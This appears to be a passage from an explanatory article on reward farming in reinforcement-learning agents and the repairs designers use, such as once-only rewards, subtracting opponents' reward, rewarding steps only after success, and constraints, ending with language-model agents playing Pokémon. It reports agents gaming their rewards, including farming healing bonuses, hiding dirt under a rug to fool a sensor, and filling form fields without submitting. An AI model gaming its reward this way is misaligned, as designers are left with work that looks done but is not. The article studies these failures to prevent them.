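A simpler way to prevent farming is to reward each achievement only once. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) used this rule for DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict the results of its actions and trains on those predictions. In Minecraft, it earned a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, from a log to a diamond. Its inputs included the largest number of each item it had held so far, which showed which rewards it had already collected.

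OpenAI's earlier agent earned reward for each of its first 20 planks. DreamerV3 earned reward only for the first, so it had to learn that it needed more to reach the next item. By the end of training, its average return was 9.1, compared with 5.1 for PPO. It found diamonds in 0.4% of episodes, but *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the journal version of the DreamerV3 paper, reports that it found at least one in every training run.

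The better of OpenAI's two agents had found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes. But it learned from human play and trained for nine days on 720 graphics processors, while DreamerV3 trained for nine days on one and used no human data. DreamerV3's environment also made the task easier by speeding up block breaking and letting the agent craft an item with a single command. Single-command crafting presumably also ruled out the recipe-book glitch.

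The only reward DreamerV3 could earn repeatedly was for health. It gained 0.01 for each heart it recovered and lost 0.01 for each heart it lost, so being hurt and healing again earned nothing overall. The Pokémon Red researchers didn't try this signed version of the healing reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* did not test whether this reward helped. Going from full health, which is ten hearts, to death loses at most 0.1, which is probably too little to discourage an agent from exploring.

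Rewarding each milestone once doesn't stop an agent from skipping one. Agents in Pokémon Red earned a reward once for each story event and still left Misty unbeaten. Minecraft avoids most of this problem because the player normally needs the earlier items to get the later ones, though an agent can sometimes skip a step. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which presents DreamerV3's successor, mentions an agent that obtained a little stone and iron from exploding monsters and treasure chests. The successor follows a sequence of prompts that name the intermediate tasks on the way to diamonds. Such prompts can direct an agent to a step it would otherwise skip, but someone has to know the right sequence.

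### Subtracting the opponent's reward

In a competitive game, a designer can subtract the opponents' reward from the agent's own. For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's. Both teams in Dota 2 can collect gold by killing computer-controlled creatures, so without the subtraction, two copies of an agent could both earn high rewards by leaving each other alone. If every hero on both sides gains 500 gold, each receives a reward of 3 before the subtraction and 0 after it.

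A team that collects gold faster than its enemy still comes out ahead under this repair, so the incentive to farm remains. But the repair gives the enemy a reason to interfere, which works when the enemy is also learning. The built-in AI in the StarCraft II battles didn't learn, so it would have kept letting the agents wear down the same shields. The repair also doesn't help in single-player games such as Pokémon Red.

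### Rewarding steps only after success

Language-model agents that use websites can farm rewards in a similar way. An agent that earns a reward for each form field it fills in can keep filling in fields and never submit the form. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends rewarding the steps only if the agent completes the task.

The guide gives no test results for web forms, but it does for an agent that answered questions by searching for information. At first the reward was a weighted sum of correctness and several extras, such as basing the answer on retrieved text and avoiding redundant searches. During training, the reward held steady at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the extras by a factor that depends on correctness:

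reward = F₁ + F₁ × sigmoid(F₁) × (sum of the extras)

F₁ measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The extras are multiplied by both F₁ and its sigmoid, which rises from 0.5 at F₁ = 0 to 0.73 at F₁ = 1. A completely wrong answer therefore earns none, a half-right one earns 31% and a perfect one earns 73%.

Verma reports that this worked, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The best version of the agent, which also included other changes to training, scored 30.8% in one 500-question evaluation and about 23.1% in another, and the guide doesn't explain the difference. Training an agent on F₁ alone, without the extra reward terms, failed because the agent searched excessively and its training collapsed.

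Under this repair, an agent that never succeeds gets no reward for partial progress, which brings back the sparse-reward problem. Verma therefore keeps some rewards and penalties active even in failed attempts, such as rewards for valid commands and penalties for loops. The guide also allows rewards for progress that a program can verify, such as a field containing the correct value rather than a click on the field.

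In Pokémon Red, a designer could withhold the healing reward until the agent reaches Cerulean City. The Bulbasaur agents that farmed this reward never got there, so they would have earned nothing for healing. But an agent that could reach the city might still farm for most of the episode before going there, so the reward would also need a limit. A trainer of language models can score a whole attempt at once, but in this game, with γ = 0.997, a reward that arrives thousands of steps after the healing would hardly affect whether the agent heals. The researchers would have to wait to see whether the agent reaches the city, then add the reward to the steps where it healed.

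### Constraints in a cleaning robot's grid

A penalty reduces the agent's reward for a behaviour, while a constraint limits how often the agent can do it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* describes a robot that has 40 steps to clean four dirty cells in a 5 × 5 grid. It can carry the dirt to a bin, one cell's worth at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so its reading rises by 1 whether the robot picks the dirt up or covers it. The true score counts only deliveries to the bin.

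The first agent's reward was the sensor reading plus potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt. The second agent also received a penalty of 2 whenever it covered a cell or ended an episode still carrying dirt. Half of each of its training batches came from 20 episodes of actual cleaning.

| Result | Sensor reward only | With penalty and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading (at most 24) | 23 | 23 |
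| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt delivered (of 4) | 0 | 2 |

The second agent clearly did better, though a hand-written program that did not exploit the reward delivered 3.6 on average across 20 layouts. The paper describes the agent as using neither trick, but its own accounts include one penalty that can only have come from ending the episode with undelivered dirt, perhaps because the agent ran out of time.

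It's hard to tell how much the penalty contributed. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its performance then fell back towards the first agent's. This suggests the penalty wasn't enough by itself. The comparison also uses only one layout.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment used a fixed penalty rather than a constraint. The argument for a real constraint is mathematical. Each rise in the sensor reading comes from dirt that the robot delivers, covers or fails to deliver before time runs out, so

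rise in sensor reading = deliveries + penalised events

If the program allows at most K penalised events, the number of deliveries is at least the rise in the reading minus K. With K = 0, a robot that raises the reading by 3 must have delivered three loads. But a robot that never moves also satisfies the constraint, so the agent still has to learn to clean. The paper didn't test this version.

The equation works because its designer knew every way to fool the sensor. The designers of the NetHack Oracle task lacked that knowledge for their task. Constraints can also block useful behaviour, as happened when PokeRL removed the Start button.

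### Playing Pokémon without a reward function

Large language models' training data includes text about Pokémon, so they can play without further training on the game. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that several had finished whole games by early 2026, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed Pokémon Blue in about 406 hours, and GPT-5, which completed Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. Gemini 3 Pro finished Pokémon Crystal, and later models finished Crystal and Emerald. None of these models received a reward during play, so they had no bonus to exploit.

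The models did have other help from surrounding software, which supplied information such as the player's location or which tiles were walkable. Some of this software also included route-finding tools. Most of these projects paused the game while the model generated its next action. The projects gave different help and counted steps differently, so their results can't be compared directly.

In 2025, Karten and colleagues organised a competition in which all agents played Pokémon Emerald under the same rules. Each agent had to play from the start until it beat the first gym leader, and the game kept running while the agent thought. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished.

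| Player | Time | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 min | |
| Heatz (first) | 40 min 13 s | scripts written by a language model, then reinforcement learning |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (second) | 1 h 14 min 43 s | reinforcement learning with many shaped bonuses |
| Average human player | 1 h 22 min 5 s | |
| Anthonys (third) | 1 h 29 min 17 s | language model with route-finding |
| Deepest (fifth) | 2 h 4 min 29 s | language model with a guidebook |

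Shaped rewards were still competitive. The Hamburg agent learned with PPO and earned rewards for milestones, new places, badges, money, levels, damaging attacks and healing. Agents had farmed this kind of healing reward in Pokémon Red, but the team's account doesn't mention farming. The agent also received a list of 38 milestones and places showing which it had reached. The team tried penalties too, such as one for each step, but every penalty made the agent fall back on safe behaviour and stop progressing. Whidden's agent had reacted similarly to losses.

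The winning team used a language model to divide the route into subgoals, write a program to check each one, and write a script for reaching it. The model revised scripts that failed. Neural networks then learned to imitate the successful scripts and improved on them through reinforcement learning, finding shorter routes and skipping unnecessary battles. The published description doesn't give the reward function for this last stage, but the agent didn't need bonuses to find the subgoals because it started from play that already reached them. The checks could still contain mistakes like the one in the NetHack Oracle task, and an agent in training might find them.

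Language-model agents avoid reward farming during play, but they still depend on what their designers know. For instance, the Deepest team's guidebook recommended choosing the water Pokémon Mudkip because the first gym leader uses rock Pokémon. A designer of shaped rewards might have used the same knowledge to give a bonus for that choice. A bad hint can also mislead the agent, but no training process reinforces behavior that exploits it.

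These agents also get stuck in ways unrelated to rewards. Karten and colleagues describe models that switched back and forth between goals, kept following failing plans, or played worse and worse after a small mistake. Without supporting software, the models they tested made almost no progress.

Newer models are still much slower than expert players. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured how many frames of Pokémon Blue they needed to earn the first badge. Opus 5 took 160,021 frames (about 45 minutes of game time), GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474, and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. Kimi K3 got only as far as delivering Professor Oak's parcel and receiving the Pokédex.
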